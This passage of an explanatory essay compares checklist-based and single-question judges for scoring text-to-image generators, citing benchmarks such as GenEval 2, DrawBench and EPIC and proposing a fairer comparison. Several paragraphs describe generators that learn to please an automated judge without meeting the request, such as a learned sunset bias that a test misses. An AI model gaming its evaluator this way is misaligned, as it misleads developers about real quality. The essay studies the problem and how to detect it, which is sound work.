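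The same paper shows that a gain on GenEval 2 may be a poor guide to ordinary use. In a blind comparison on DrawBench, whose 200 prompts are more varied, people compared the corrected pictures with those from four alternatives. Their judgments showed no significant difference in how well the pictures matched the prompts.

### Where lists of questions fail

A likely reason for that result is that lists of requirements are less complete for natural prompts. A generator can satisfy every item on an incomplete list and still fail to meet the request. An AI audit in *EPIC* found that the list covered the whole prompt for 97.6% of GenEval 2's prompts but only 73.5% of DrawBench's.

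The answers can be wrong even when the questions are right. The checker in *EPIC* was usually correct when it passed a requirement, but it confirmed only 62% of the requirements that a picture met, and 37% of those about actions and who does what to whom. GenEval 2's judge also underrated actions. For verbs such as "chasing" and "jumping over", it gave four leading generators an average score of 31.4, while people gave them 65.0. Training on those answers might teach a model to draw animals chasing each other in exaggerated poses because the judge recognises them.

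Some prompts make sense only as a whole. For "a lawyer who is a shark in court", a simple checklist would check for a lawyer and a shark, and give full marks to a picture of a lawyer beside an actual shark. *Presence Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) tests image generators on figurative prompts with four multiple-choice questions per prompt. One question checks that the intended subject is visible, and another checks that the figure of speech isn't drawn as an object. Separate questions can handle metaphor, but only if their writer has understood the whole prompt.

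Other faults don't belong to any single part of a specification, so questions about individual parts can miss them. According to *DynEval* (2026), GenEval and DPG-Bench, another popular test, often give high scores to distorted pictures that people rate poorly. Li and colleagues deliberately biased their vision-language model toward sunsets. A generator trained with a rival method learned the bias, and over 80% of its pictures had unrequested sunset light. Its geometric mean on GenEval 2 was still 37.6, above the untrained generator's 31.8, because the test has no question about unrequested lighting. *GenOlympiad* (2026), a test of the newest image generators, scores aesthetics separately.

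A generator trained on a fixed list of questions may also learn to score well with the judge without meeting the specification, like the one that drew a solid wooden horse instead of a shape in steam. One way to detect this is to test with a judge from another model family. Li and colleagues' own method gained 17.2 points with the Qwen judge and 14.0 with InternVL3.5, so most of its improvement doesn't depend on traits specific to the Qwen family.

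### What separate questions cost

A single large question needs one answer per picture, whereas TIFA's benchmark averages 6.3 questions per prompt and GenEval 2 has up to ten. Judging eight pictures for a ten-atom prompt therefore takes 80 answers instead of eight. A judge can avoid some of this work by processing each picture once and reusing the result for every question. *EPIC* uses object detectors and other small tools for most checks, so it needs only 2.5 calls to a large model per prompt, compared with 9.1 for an earlier system for correcting pictures.

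Writing good lists also takes effort. In *Easier Painting Than Thinking*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a test with about 13,500 human-checked questions for 1,080 prompts. They justify the effort by arguing that a judge with a single question must first work out what a prompt implies, such as the juice that bursts from a squeezed tomato, and its mistakes then add up. A list spells out these implications once, and the researchers could reuse it for all 28 generators they tested. The same effort is harder to justify in training, where a developer may use tens of thousands of prompts, each for only a few groups of pictures.

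### A fairer comparison

To settle the dispute, researchers would need pairs of pictures for the same prompt, one fully correct and one with a single error. The prompts should come from ordinary users, with some from templates for comparison. People should decide which picture is correct without using the lists that the judges receive. The same judge would then score every picture in four ways:

- one question about the whole prompt
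- one question about the whole prompt, after the judge has written out its own observations
- one overall rating with the list of parts in view
- separate answers to each question on the list, combined by each of the four rules

The judge should have the same amount of computation for both methods, so the single large question could be asked several times in different wordings and the answers averaged. Half of the lists of small questions should come from a language model and half from people. If two methods disagree on about a tenth of the pairs, 2,000 pairs are enough to detect a difference of two points. Researchers should repeat the test with weak and strong judges, and also run it on text, using pairs of kettle announcements that differ in one constraint.

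If the separate answers do better only with lists that people wrote, the main difficulty is writing the questions, and automatic checklists will help little outside benchmarks. If they do better only with weak judges, better models will make splitting unnecessary. If they do better with strong judges, natural prompts and automatic lists, developers have good reason to ask the extra questions. If one rating with the list in view does as well as separate answers, the list helps mainly by reminding the judge what to check, and a developer can get most of the benefit from a single answer.
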